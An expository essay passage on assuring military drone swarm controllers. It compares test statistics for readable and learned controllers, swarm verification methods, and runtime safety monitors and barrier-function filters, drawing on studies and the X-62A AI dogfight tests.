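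Wind is an obvious condition to test for a flying swarm, but others are hard to think of. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran her over. The robotaxi's software did not detect her beneath the car, began to pull over and dragged her 20 feet (Bauranov 2026, *Crash Course for Robotaxis*). Sparrow and colleagues doubt that testing a random sample of situations can solve this problem for autonomous systems, because testers probably won't know how often each situation will arise, even when no enemy is involved.

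Tate and colleagues recommend limiting a licence to the conditions that testers have covered. A reconnaissance drone might first qualify for light wind over flat ground, then for stronger wind or obstacles but not both, and eventually for general use. The Institute for Defense Analyses notes that a certificate of roadworthiness does not clear a car for off-road military operations. Limiting licences in this way avoids applying test results to untested conditions, but it works only if someone can tell when a mission has left the licensed conditions, and an enemy may choose to fight outside them.

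An enemy can also make a rare failure common, even within the licensed conditions. Suppose B fails whenever two aircraft approach it from one particular pair of angles, which happens by chance once in 100,000 flights. A programme of 3,000 flights has a 3% chance of revealing the fault. An enemy who discovers it can cause the failure every time by sending two decoys. The weakness in the Go program KataGo was similar. Porter and colleagues therefore want testers to compare how quickly an enemy can find new exploits with how quickly the system's owners can counter them.

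For B, a counter usually means retraining, which can change any of its 5,955 weights. The retrained network is a different controller, and none of the 3,000 flights tested it. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair to ordinary software can also introduce a new fault, and that apparently the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the program for a long time without trouble. If a full test takes five months and an enemy needs one month to find the next weakness, the owners must either fly a network with little evidence behind it or keep one with a known fault. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the rapid pace of such changes among the reasons results from particular tests may not generalise.

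Changing one threshold in A also makes its flight record out of date, but an engineer can see which rules the change leaves alone and concentrate new tests on the rest. The comparison with working animals is weakest here, because continual training is supposed to keep a dolphin reliable, whereas each round of training gives a network's testers a new controller to examine. Tate and colleagues recommend periodic recertification for systems that keep learning. If B's weights stay fixed, practice does not improve it. Fortune (2015) reported that driving in good conditions did not prepare Google's driverless cars for rough ones, so any improvement had to come from a software upgrade.

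A computer could simulate 3,000 missions overnight, but the resulting bound on the failure rate would apply only to the simulator. In the Brussels experiments described earlier, networks did about as well as state machines in simulation but far worse on real robots. Even a million simulated flights without a failure would not expose a fault that depends on something the simulator does not reproduce, such as how a real propeller behaves in rain. Testers can check a simulator against real flights for common events, but checking that it produces one-in-a-thousand failures at the right rate takes thousands of real flights.

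Porter and colleagues concede that some systems are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. For these they borrow a method from hospitals, which give junior doctors responsibility in stages. The military first deploys the system with only its least risky skill, under supervision, while the system records what it would have done with the riskier ones. This produces evidence from real conditions, but only as fast as real missions occur.

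Failures of different drones may also not be independent. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment across a whole force. Human pilots have different weaknesses, so a manoeuvre that confuses one may not confuse another.

In the example of 100 drones with a 0.0001 chance of a fault, a fully shared fault would occur once in 10,000 flights instead of once in 100, but all 100 drones would leave the box together. The average number of stray drones per flight is the same, but a safety crew can probably handle one stray, while a hundred at once could be a disaster. Shared faults also make each test flight less informative. Testers who fly thirty drones 3,000 times record 90,000 drone flights, but if all thirty respond to the same gust in the same way, they have only 3,000 independent trials. This applies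 equally to A, whose drones also run identical software.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose the tests are representative and nobody retrains anything. The figures below are invented. A successful search earns 1 point, and a flight in which any drone leaves the box loses 50 points. A controller's average score is its success rate minus 50 times its violation rate.

Controller A succeeds on 75% of flights, and its engineers have shown that its violation rate is at most 0.001, so its score is at least 0.75 − 50 × 0.001 = 0.70. Controller B succeeds on 90% of flights, so it also scores at least 0.70 if its violation rate is at most 0.004 (0.90 − 50 × 0.004 = 0.70). Ruling out a higher violation rate for B at 95% confidence takes 748 runs without a violation.

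The cost of a violation changes that number a great deal.

| Cost of leaving the box | A's score | Violation rate at which B matches A | Clean runs B needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.016 | 186 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.004 | 748 |
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.00175 | 1,711 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.0013 | 2,303 |

The cost of a violation might be set at 10 for an empty desert range and 500 for a box beside an airport. As the cost rises, B's extra successes matter less and its violation rate has to be closer to A's, so the number of clean runs it needs approaches 2,995. Above a cost of 750, A's score calculated from its bound is below zero, so A is better left on the ground. B is then worth flying only if its tests rule out any violation rate above 0.90 divided by the cost, which takes about 2,660 clean runs at a cost of 800.

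Judging B by its 95% bound means assuming that its violation rate is almost as high as the evidence allows. A decision-maker could instead use the expected violation rate, which is the average of all the possible rates, weighted by how plausible each is after the tests. Littlewood and Strigini use a simple version of this calculation. For someone who starts out knowing nothing about the success rate, the expected chance of success after n successes in n trials is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the expected violation rate after n clean runs is 1/(n + 2).

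The same standard must apply to A. If A's bound came from 2,995 clean runs, its expected rate is about 0.00033 and its score rises to 0.73. The next table gives B's score for different numbers of test runs, with the penalty for a violation set back to 50.

| Clean runs of B | B's score by its 95% bound (A scores 0.70) | B's score by its expected rate (A scores 0.73) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.58 | 0.41 |
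| 300 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 750 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 1,500 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 3,000 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Judged by the expected rate, B catches up after 298 clean runs. One authority could therefore approve B and another reject it after the same 300 flights, even though they agree on every observation.

The expected rate suits someone who makes many such decisions and wants the best average result, such as a commander who loses people when searches fail, while the bound suits an authority that answers for harm to bystanders and would rather delay a good controller than approve a bad one. The expected rate also depends on what the decision-maker believed before the tests. Littlewood and Strigini's rule assumes that every rate was equally plausible beforehand. This is rather pessimistic for a controller that has already done well in development, but may be too optimistic for one with a hidden trigger that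 an enemy could find.

A good controller can fail to meet the bound. Suppose B's true violation rate is 0.002, which gives it a true score of 0.80, well above A's. Its chance of completing 748 flights without a violation is only 22%. Even with a true rate of 0.001, the same as A's bound, it would pass less than half the time. B would be more likely to pass a test that tolerates one violation, but that test would take 1,185 flights to support the same claim.

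This comparison depends heavily on A's figure of 0.001. If A had only the same 748 clean runs as evidence, its bound would also be 0.004 and its score would be 0.55, well below B's 0.70. Equal numbers of clean flights give equal bounds, so B scores higher at every budget when flight records are the only evidence. A scores higher only if reading its rules provides evidence that would otherwise take thousands of flights. Formal proofs about B's network could provide some of that evidence for B, and so could a simple monitor that overrides the network near the edge of the box.

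## Whether inspectable rules make a swarm predictable

Reading controller A's rules can replace thousands of test flights only if a reader can predict from one drone's rules what thirty drones will do together. Advocates of inspectable controllers often assume this is possible, but tests on swarms with much simpler rules than A's have given the assumption little support.

### Simple rules, surprising swarms

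In 1987 Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics researcher, published a way to animate flocks of birds. Each simulated bird kept clear of its neighbours, matched their speed and direction, and moved towards the middle of the birds nearby. When the birds also had a rule for steering round obstacles, a flock that met a pillar split in two and rejoined on the far side, although none of the rules covered splitting or rejoining.

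Reynolds wanted only a convincing picture, but gathering is a harder test because a swarm either gathers or it doesn't. In 2014 Gauci, Chen and colleagues, in *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, looked for the simplest controller that would bring e-puck robots together in one cluster. Each robot had a single sensor that detected only whether another robot was straight ahead. It had no memory and did no arithmetic. Its controller consisted of four numbers, the left and right wheel speeds when it saw a robot and when it didn't. The team tried 21 settings for each number and ran each of the resulting 194,481 controllers in 100 simulations with ten robots.

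Under the best controller, a robot reverses clockwise in a circle of radius 14.45 centimetres when it sees no other robot, and spins clockwise on the spot when it sees one. The more intuitive rule of driving straight towards a visible robot did worse.

The winning rules work because each spin moves the centre of the robot's circle. Suppose that the centre is a distance d from a stationary robot. The moving robot reverses until the other comes into view, then spins until it loses sight of it, and the new distance is

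d′ = √(d² − 4Rr)

where R is the radius of the circle and r is the radius of a robot, 3.7 centimetres. From 50 centimetres the distance falls to 47.8, then to 45.5, and the robots count as gathered after at most ten laps, or about 84 seconds. With this controller, up to 1,000 simulated robots consistently formed a single cluster. In thirty experiments with forty real e-pucks, 98.6% of the robots ended up in one cluster.

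Gauci and colleagues also published a proof that two moving robots always gather, but had none for larger groups. Daymude, Harasha and colleagues proved in *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation* (2021) that four or more robots can get stuck permanently. If two robots stand back to back, neither sees anyone, so both try to reverse and each blocks the other. Several such pairs, placed out of each other's sight, never gather. Real e-pucks do not stay stuck, because their wheels slip and their pushes are uneven. In simulation, small sensor errors did little harm, but larger ones kept the swarm from gathering in the time allowed.

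Experts also predicted failures that did not happen. The roboticist Aaron Becker conjectured that robots starting in a symmetrical ring would circle one another indefinitely. When Daymude and colleagues simulated the ring, the robots gathered, although in small swarms they kept touching and moving apart.

In *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, Steinberg and Solovey (2025) then found a gap in the proof for two robots. Two robots can reverse round the same circle, one behind the other, without either ever entering the other's line of sight. The 2014 controller failed to gather two robots in 4.24% of 10,000 simulated random starts. Steinberg and Solovey also proved that no choice of the four numbers gathers swarms of every size from every starting position. Their proof assumes no noise and no slipping wheels, but in simulations that included both, a robot surrounded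 by a ring of others still sometimes stayed separate from them. These failures generally became more common as the ring grew.

The whole controller fits on one line, and it took eleven years for anyone to publish the mistake in its proof for two robots.

### From two drones to thirty

A reader who checks A's rules one at a time can miss a collision that they allow together. A drone switches to Avoid when another comes within 15 metres, which seems far enough to keep them five metres apart. But all sweeping drones fly at the same height, so two can meet head-on, each flying at ten metres a second. With the reaction time and braking used earlier in the assurance case, each needs 13 metres to stop. They need 26 metres in total but have only 15, so they collide less than a second after detecting each other.

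An engineer who thinks of this case can work it out on paper, because it involves only two drones. With thirty drones there are far too many cases to go through this way. Each drone can be in any of six states, so the swarm has 6³⁰ joint states. The number is much smaller if only the number of drones in each state matters. Thirty drones and five dividers separating the six states fill a row of 35 places, and choosing five of those places for the dividers gives 35! / (30! × 5!) = 324,632 arrangements.

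| What the description records | Number of joint states |
|---|---|
| How many drones are in each state | 324,632 |
| Which state each drone is in | about 2 × 10²³ |
| Each drone's state and its position, to the nearest 20-metre cube | about 2 × 10¹⁴⁶ |

A computer could easily go through every state in the top row, but those states don't record whether any two drones are about to collide. No computer could go through the states in the middle row one at a time, let alone those in the last row, which divides the box into 12,500 cubes and still leaves out speed, direction and battery level.

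### Checking every possible run

Model checking examines every run of a system, not just a sample. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states and the possible moves between them, and specifies a property that should hold. A program then searches all the runs and either confirms the property or produces a counterexample, which is a run that breaks it.

*Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) applied temporal verification to the alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep a swarm within radio contact. A robot drives forward until it hears from too few others, then turns round. When it regains contact, it turns in a random direction. The paper modelled robots on a small grid whose edges joined up, so that a robot leaving at the top reappeared at the bottom, and checked whether every robot that lost contact would eventually regain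 it.

Dixon and colleagues found that the property failed in every case they tried with three robots. In one counterexample, two robots drive north side by side while a third drives south. The third loses contact after one step, turns round and follows them north, but all three move at the same speed, so it never catches up. The failure is easy to understand once seen, and the algorithm's designers already knew of the flaw. Dixon and colleagues also reproduced it in a separate simulation.

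With two robots, the property held if both moved at the same time and failed if they took turns. Dixon and colleagues judged simultaneous movement the better match for the real robots, but the robots' rules don't determine which timing applies.

Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015), in *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, made model checking of swarms faster. They described every robot's position relative to one reference robot, so that a swarm and the same swarm shifted three squares east counted as a single state. For three robots on a six-by-six grid, this cut the checking time from almost ten hours to seven minutes. The largest grid they could check with three robots grew from eight squares a side to sixteen. But on the eight-by-eight grid, each extra robot multiplies the states in the original model by 512, and with four robots they could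 only find a counterexample from restricted starting positions.

Antuña and colleagues also wrote their own model of the alpha algorithm, with a more explicit rule for avoiding collisions. In their model, the property held for two robots taking strict turns on a five-by-five grid, whereas Dixon and colleagues had found that it failed. Antuña and colleagues said that someone would have to investigate whether either model was wrong. Model checking gives exact results, but only about the model, and two careful teams built different models from the same short list of rules.

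### Counting robots instead of tracking them

Konur, Dixon and Fisher, in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, handled much larger swarms by modelling only how many robots were in each of five states and how many changed state at each step. Their robots used energy as they searched for food, grabbed it, carried it home and rested. With PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, the researchers verified that the total energy of swarms of 100 to 500 robots, which started at 2 million units, would never fall below 1.9 million within the time limit. In a variant where robots decided when to search again based on recent success, there was a 99% chance that at least ten would be searching at any time after the first 2,000 seconds.

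These results cover every run of the model, but the model leaves out the robots' positions and collision avoidance. It also moves average numbers of robots between states, rounded to whole robots, so it can't represent a run in which unusually many robots fail together.

Applying the same method to controller A shows how much the missing positions can matter. Considering only Sweep and Avoid, suppose that each second a sweeping drone has a 2% chance of entering Avoid and an avoiding drone has a 20% chance of returning to Sweep. On average, as many drones enter Avoid as leave it when about 2.7 of the thirty are avoiding.

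But a drone that swerves may fly into another's path. Suppose that each avoiding drone adds one percentage point to every sweeping drone's chance of entering Avoid. The balance then moves to about 12.7 avoiding drones, so two-fifths of the swarm is dodging instead of searching. A's rules are the same in both cases, but the drones get in each other's way more often in the second. How often they do so depends on their speed and spacing and on the shape of the box, and engineers would have to measure it in simulation or flight.

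When a model is too large to search completely, engineers can use statistical model checking, which runs the model at random many times and estimates how often the property holds. Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt's *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming* applies both this method and exhaustive search to a swarm of flying vehicles that looks for a target the way ants look for food. By a standard bound, about 18,400 random runs are enough to estimate any probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however large the model is. As with simulated flights, the result applies only to the model.

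### Proofs for any number of robots

A proof for a swarm of thirty drones doesn't automatically hold for 29, so it may no longer apply after one drone crashes. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) lists this among the main difficulties with swarms. Parameterised verification is an attempt to prove a property for every number of robots at once.

The usual way to check a swarm's rules for any number of robots is to look for a cutoff, a number beyond which no new kind of failure can appear. Suppose drones share a landing pad that only one may use at a time. Each drone checks that the pad is free, then announces that it is taking it. One drone alone is safe. With two, both can check before either announces, and both land. Adding 28 more drones creates no new kind of failure, because any clash on the pad involves two drones that both checked before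 either announced. If the designers combine the check and the announcement into a single step, a test with two drones passes, and so would a test with any number.

For gathering, a proof that a controller works with two robots does not show that it works with more. Steinberg and Solovey found a controller that provably gathers two robots, in which each robot spins on the spot until it sees the other and then drives straight ahead. Their theorem implies that this controller fails for some larger number of robots.

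No general procedure can solve the problem for all systems. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) gives a method of finding cutoffs for a restricted class of systems, but a cutoff may not exist. In *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (2017), Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues showed that, when the number of places on the ring is unknown, safety is decidable if all the robots move together. If they move at different times, it is undecidable, meaning that no program could answer correctly for every algorithm. They add that earlier handwritten proofs for such algorithms had been error-prone. Errors were later found in the 2014 gathering proof too.

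Restricting how robots interact makes more systems checkable. *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, by Lomuscio and Pirovano, models swarms in which a robot can act alone or with its environment, or all the robots can act at once. The method can often determine whether such a swarm, whatever its size, recovers from faults such as a wrong value in a robot's memory, and Lomuscio and Pirovano tried it on a foraging swarm. But two robots cannot interact directly in these models, whereas A's Avoid rule is entirely about one drone reacting to another. Faults also strike each robot independently, so the models do not cover a gust that upsets all thirty drones at once.

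Parameterised methods can already handle some questions a military user would ask, such as whether two robots could ever be in a restricted area at the same time. So far they handle A's landing rules better than its spacing.

### Assuring the whole swarm

If nobody can derive a swarm's behaviour from one robot's rules, the safety requirements have to describe the swarm as a whole. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach to assuring emergent behaviour, proposing a six-stage process that runs from defining the scope and safety requirements to deployment. In the invented mission, a requirement might be that no more than five drones are ever in Avoid at the same time, which no individual drone could check.

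AERoS adapts AMLAS, a process for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. The adaptation makes sense because engineers can't trace a swarm's emergent behaviour to a line of code, just as they can't trace a neural network's behaviour to one weight. But it complicates the case for readable controllers, since a readable controller run by a swarm goes through a process designed for learned ones.

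On verification, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) criticises earlier formal models of swarms for not using simulation data, which would tie the models to the systems they represent. In the Avoid example, this would mean measuring the crowding effect in simulation before adding it to the model.

In 2020, Edmund Hunt and Sabine Hauert, who also worked on AERoS, published a shorter tool, a checklist of questions for teams that want to take a robot swarm out of the laboratory. It is quick to use and may prompt someone to ask about head-on meetings, but it doesn't provide the evidence to answer the question.

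### When two swarms meet

All these methods assume that somebody knows the rules of every robot. An opposing swarm breaks that assumption, and even simple rules can interact badly with rules their designer never saw. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two booksellers on Amazon asking millions of dollars for a textbook on flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, and the second seller's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each rule was reasonable on its own, but together they raised the price by about 27% per round until it passed $23 million.

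The closest formal work, *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), handles an unknown number of agents. Its example is a robot swarm of unknown size attacking a position defended by a robot cannon. However, the model includes the attackers' possible behaviour, which a real defender wouldn't know.

Engineers can instead leave the enemy's actions open in the model. The kind of model that Lomuscio and Pirovano use allows this, and the checker calculates the lowest and highest probability of an outcome across all possible choices. The outcome is then at least as likely as the lowest probability, whatever the enemy does.

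For controller A, though, the guarantee would be close to worthless. Avoid takes priority over Turn back, so an enemy drone faster than ten metres a second could approach from inside the box and chase one of A's drones out. The lowest probability of staying in the box would be zero. To get a useful result, engineers would have to assume limits on the enemy's speed and numbers, and an intelligence officer would have to vouch for those limits. Controller B would need the same assumptions, and its designers would also have to find out what its drones do when chased.

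### What readable rules still buy

Readable rules give engineers a starting point for a model of the swarm. The alpha algorithm's designers had already drawn it as a state machine, and Dixon's team built their model from that. Coppola and colleagues cite several studies that predicted a swarm's behaviour over time from the state machine each robot ran. They also say that people can read and adjust behaviour trees, but understanding one in a swarm still takes careful experiments, because the tree doesn't show how a robot's actions change what it will sense next.

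Engineers could also build a counting model for B by watching its drones and sorting their behaviour into types such as searching and swerving. But they would have to guess where one type ends and another begins, and their types might leave out differences in how the network behaves. They don't have to guess with A, because its states are exact and each drone can log them.

Readable rules also make it easier to trace a fault and repair it, whereas a neural network would usually need retraining. Steinberg and Solovey saw two robots following each other round a circle, so they made the circle too small for two robots to share. They changed one of the controller's four numbers from −0.7 to −0.18, which cut the radius from 14.45 centimetres to 3.67. The revised controller gathered two robots in all 10,000 simulated starts, though they have not proved that it always will. In larger swarms, a robot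 inside a ring of six to eleven others still failed to join them in a substantial number of runs.

An engineer could prevent A's head-on collision by raising the Avoid distance from 15 metres to 35, which leaves two drones room to stop. The table of states shows that the distance for leaving Avoid, now 20 metres, must go up too, or drones would leave the state and re-enter it at the next reading. But the table doesn't show how the change would affect the search. If thirty drones are scattered at random at the same height, each has another within 15 metres about 2% of the time and within 35 metres about 11% of the time. The repair for two drones could therefore jam the swarm, and the engineers would need a model or test flights to find out.

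A model can reduce the number of flights needed because common events are quick to measure. Thirty drones flying for twenty minutes produce 36,000 drone-seconds of data, so a few flights give a fair estimate of how often a sweeping drone enters Avoid. The model can then combine such rates to estimate the chance of something rare, such as twenty drones avoiding at once, which might take thousands of flights to observe directly. The estimate depends on the rates staying the same when the swarm is crowded, and engineers can test that by crowding the drones on purpose. A's bound of 0.001 on leaving the box, which gave it the advantage over B in the earlier comparison, could come from this kind of work but not from reading the six states.

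## Learned controllers inside a checked safety limit

In runtime assurance, a simple, checked monitor overrides a complex controller that is about to break a safety limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces the idea with an incident from May 2016, when a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona and his F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system, Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

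The method doesn't depend on who or what is flying, so a neural network can take the student's place. The invented mission therefore has a third candidate, controller C, which is controller B's network with a monitor between it and the motors. If someone can read and check the monitor, they don't have to read the network's 5,955 weights.

### One step of a monitored flight

Suppose C repeats the same cycle ten times a second.

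1. The network takes its 24 inputs and proposes a velocity.
2. The monitor predicts where the drone would be, and how fast it would be moving, if it obeyed for a tenth of a second.
3. The monitor checks whether a simple backup, which brakes and hovers, could still stop the drone inside the box from there.
4. If it could, the proposal goes to the motors unchanged. Otherwise the backup flies the drone.

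The check in step 3 is necessary because a drone can be inside the box but unable to avoid leaving it, for instance when it is one metre from the side and flying towards it at ten metres a second. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that obey a limit now from the smaller set of states from which the system can keep obeying it.

With the reaction time and braking from the assurance case above, a drone flying straight out at speed v needs 0.3v + v²/10 metres to stop, which is 13 metres at full speed. Suppose the network keeps pushing a drone outwards at ten metres a second. At 15 metres from the side, another step would leave 14 metres, which is enough, so the monitor lets the command through. At 13.5 metres, another step would leave only 12.5, so the backup brakes at once and the drone stops half a metre inside the box. A real monitor would add margins for wind and position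 error.

Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. They trace the aerospace version to Sha, who in 2001 described the idea as using "simplicity to control complexity".

The monitor solves much of the retraining problem, because the argument that C stays in the box depends on the monitor, the backup and the physics of braking, not on the network's weights. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change the primary controller. They also say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace it.

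A monitor must also not intervene too often. The Auto GCAS team ranked "do no harm" first among its requirements, "do not interfere" second, and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. A 1995 study investigated when an intervention counts as needless by having pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The engineers decided that the system should intervene only when there was less than 1.5 seconds to spare. C has nobody on board to switch off the monitor, but every false alarm interrupts its search.

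### The ASTM practice

The standards body ASTM published F3269, a practice for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The 2021 revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, defines a "complex function" as anything that has not gone through accepted assurance processes such as DO-178C. C's network certainly fits this definition. Four checked components surround the complex function.

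| Component | Its job | In controller C |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Tests incoming data for range and physical consistency | Rejects a position 50 metres from the one a tenth of a second earlier |
| Safety monitor | Detects that the aircraft is heading for a limit | Compares stopping distance with distance to the side |
| Switch | Connects exactly one source of commands to the aircraft | Selects the network or the backup |
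| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe, using only checked data | Brakes and hovers |

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that these components need the same assurance level as the function they bound. If keeping drones apart over a crowd ranks as level A, the monitor must meet level A. That is much easier for a few dozen lines of code written to requirements than for a trained network, because tracing and coverage work normally on the code but mean little for the network.

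The practice also requires designers to work out where the protection applies, which is wherever some monitor can detect trouble and some backup can cope with it. If C's monitor works wherever the drone has a trustworthy position, and its backup can hold the drone still in winds of up to eight metres a second, then C has no protection in stronger winds or where an enemy is jamming the satellite signal. Designers must ensure that nobody uses the system in those conditions. ASTM adds that they should not use a monitor to make up for a badly designed controller.

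### Changing the command as little as possible

A full brake is a crude response to a command that was only slightly wrong. Control barrier functions offer a gentler one. The engineer chooses a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, then requires at every moment that

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. When h is large it may fall quickly. As it nears zero, the permitted rate of fall shrinks to nothing. A system that starts with a positive h and always obeys the condition has h(t) ≥ h(0) × e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

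The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

choose u to minimise |u − u_proposed|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh for every limit

Here u_proposed is the network's command, and u, the command that goes to the motors, is the permitted command nearest to it. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) shows how to combine barrier conditions with performance goals in one optimization problem of this kind, intended for cars.

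For two drones that must stay five metres apart, let d be the distance between them and take h = d² − 25. If p is the position of one drone relative to the other, and v₁ and v₂ are their velocities, then dh/dt = 2p · (v₁ − v₂). When they fly straight at each other this is −2d times their closing speed, so the condition becomes

closing speed ≤ α(d² − 25) / 2d

With α = 1 the filter allows the following speeds.

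| Distance (m) | h | Highest closing speed (m/s) | Each drone's half (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1,656 | 20.2 | 10.1 |
| 30 | 875 | 14.6 | 7.3 |
| 15 | 200 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 75 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 11 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The drones start slowing just inside 41 metres, whereas controller A's Avoid rule triggers at 15 metres, too late to prevent a head-on collision. The filter also limits only the part of the velocity that points at the neighbour. Suppose a drone is 15 metres from its neighbour and its proposed velocity is 10 metres a second at 45 degrees to the line between them, which is 7.1 towards the neighbour and 7.1 sideways. The filter cuts the speed towards the neighbour to 3.3 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the drone passes to one side at 7.8 metres a second.

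All this assumes that the drone can do what the filter commands. With α = 1, two drones meeting head-on must each brake at 5.1 metres per second squared when the filter first acts, slightly above their limit of 5. With α = 2 the figure is 10.6, about twice that limit. At 0.9 it is 4.6. A much smaller α is safer still but makes the drones brake far too early. At 0.1 they would start slowing 400 metres apart, in a box one kilometre wide.

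Engineers disagree about whether barrier filters avoid chatter, the rapid flipping between two controllers that a plain switch can cause. Hobbs and colleagues say they do. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter among the filters' faults, along with the computing load, and favors Simplex for machines with little processing power. One possible reason for the disagreement is that a real computer applies the filter at intervals, not continuously. For a drone costing $3,500, Simplex may well be the better choice because it needs less computing.

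### Filters on whole swarms

Thirty drones form 435 pairs, each with its own limit, but no drone has to handle them all. Each drone takes half of every limit it shares with a nearby drone, as in the last column of the table. If both drones keep to their halves, together they satisfy the full limit, and neither needs to know what the other is about to do. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, similarly gave each agent its own Simplex monitor and backup. They proved that if every local instance preserves safety, the whole group is safe. Their test cases included a flock avoiding collisions and ground rovers driving between waypoints.

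A proof like this covers only the safety limit, so it avoids much of the difficulty of predicting a swarm's behavior from one robot's rules. It does not cover how long the search will take or where the drones will bunch up.

*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) tested a safety filter in simulations where drones had to take up places in a formation. In one experiment, all 720 runs without the filter ended in collisions, and none did with it. Across all 21,088 runs in the study, the main controller produced overlaps between drones in five, each lasting one or two time steps and amounting to less than 1% of a drone's diameter. Four of the five happened in jams among 150 or 300 drones, when the filter could find no safe command and fell back on the least bad one. The filter made formation 14–23% slower. The controller drew on ideas from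 ant colonies, so the study is better evidence about filters than about neural networks.

Filters have performed worse when the robot must also estimate where the danger is. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested a filter on learned policies for robots other than drones, working near moving hazards. The filter reduced collisions from 65.6% of episodes to 27.3%, which is still too many for any authority to rely on it. Task completion did not differ significantly, at 61.4% of episodes with the filter and 62.9% without it.

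Writing a good h by hand gets harder as the robots' dynamics get more complicated, so some researchers train a network to be the barrier function. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) trained a barrier and a flight policy together on eight simulated agents, then tested them on up to 1,024 in a space of fixed size. The safety rate stayed above 80% with more than 1,000 agents. As in the α example, handwritten barriers with α = 0.1 were about as safe, but many agents never reached their goals. With α = 1, the commands hit the motors' limits and safety fell. On real hardware, six small drones swapped places in 32 trials without a collision.

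That 80% is remarkable for a network trained with eight agents, but it is far short of a bound of one violation in a thousand flights. Zhang, So and colleagues prove that a true barrier function of their type would keep a group of any size safe, but they can't show that the trained network is one, and they call formally verifying it difficult, if not impossible. With a learned barrier, safety therefore depends again on a network that is hard to verify, which is the problem the monitor was meant to remove.

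The same applies to training a network to behave as if it had a safety filter and then flying it without one. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) did this with real drones. In 18 flights around stacks of buckets, no propeller came within three centimetres of a rim. But in a tight layout, the policy steered two drones together in the central gap and they touched. A filter running on board could have blocked those commands.

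### Machine-learning agents in a fighter

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 modified so that software can fly it. In a DARPA programme, machine-learning agents began flying it in late 2022, having taught themselves to dogfight in "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems in the early flights but some differences from simulation. In September 2023 the aircraft flew against a crewed F-16. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the team built up from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones, then to nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, the jets were little more than a second apart.

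The limits on the agents came partly from software and partly from people. Breaking Defense describes safety algorithms that the team wrote for the AI pilot, sometimes revising the flight software within a day. It also reports DARPA's claim that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently and never had to during the dogfights. Their role was to guard against software failure, the reverse of Auto GCAS, which protects a pilot from his own failure.

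These flights are good evidence that a team can test a learned controller at close quarters if something outside the controller can stop it, but they are weak evidence about the agents themselves. Even a clean record in all 21 test flights would rule out only failure rates above about 13%. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, so the flights did not all test the same system. The arrangement also doesn't carry over to swarms of cheap drones. A small drone has no cockpit, and one operator on the ground can't watch thirty drones with a second's warning for each, so C's monitor has to be automatic.

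### Where the limits break down

Two drones that need to swap places fly straight at each other. The filter removes forward speed from both, and neither was commanded to move sideways, so they creep to five metres apart and hover until their batteries run low. In *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems*, Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019) proved that such deadlocks exist at the edge of the safe region, where the pushes on the robots balance. They also found that the analysis gets roughly exponentially harder with each added robot. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) presents a provably correct method for robots to free themselves without a central computer.

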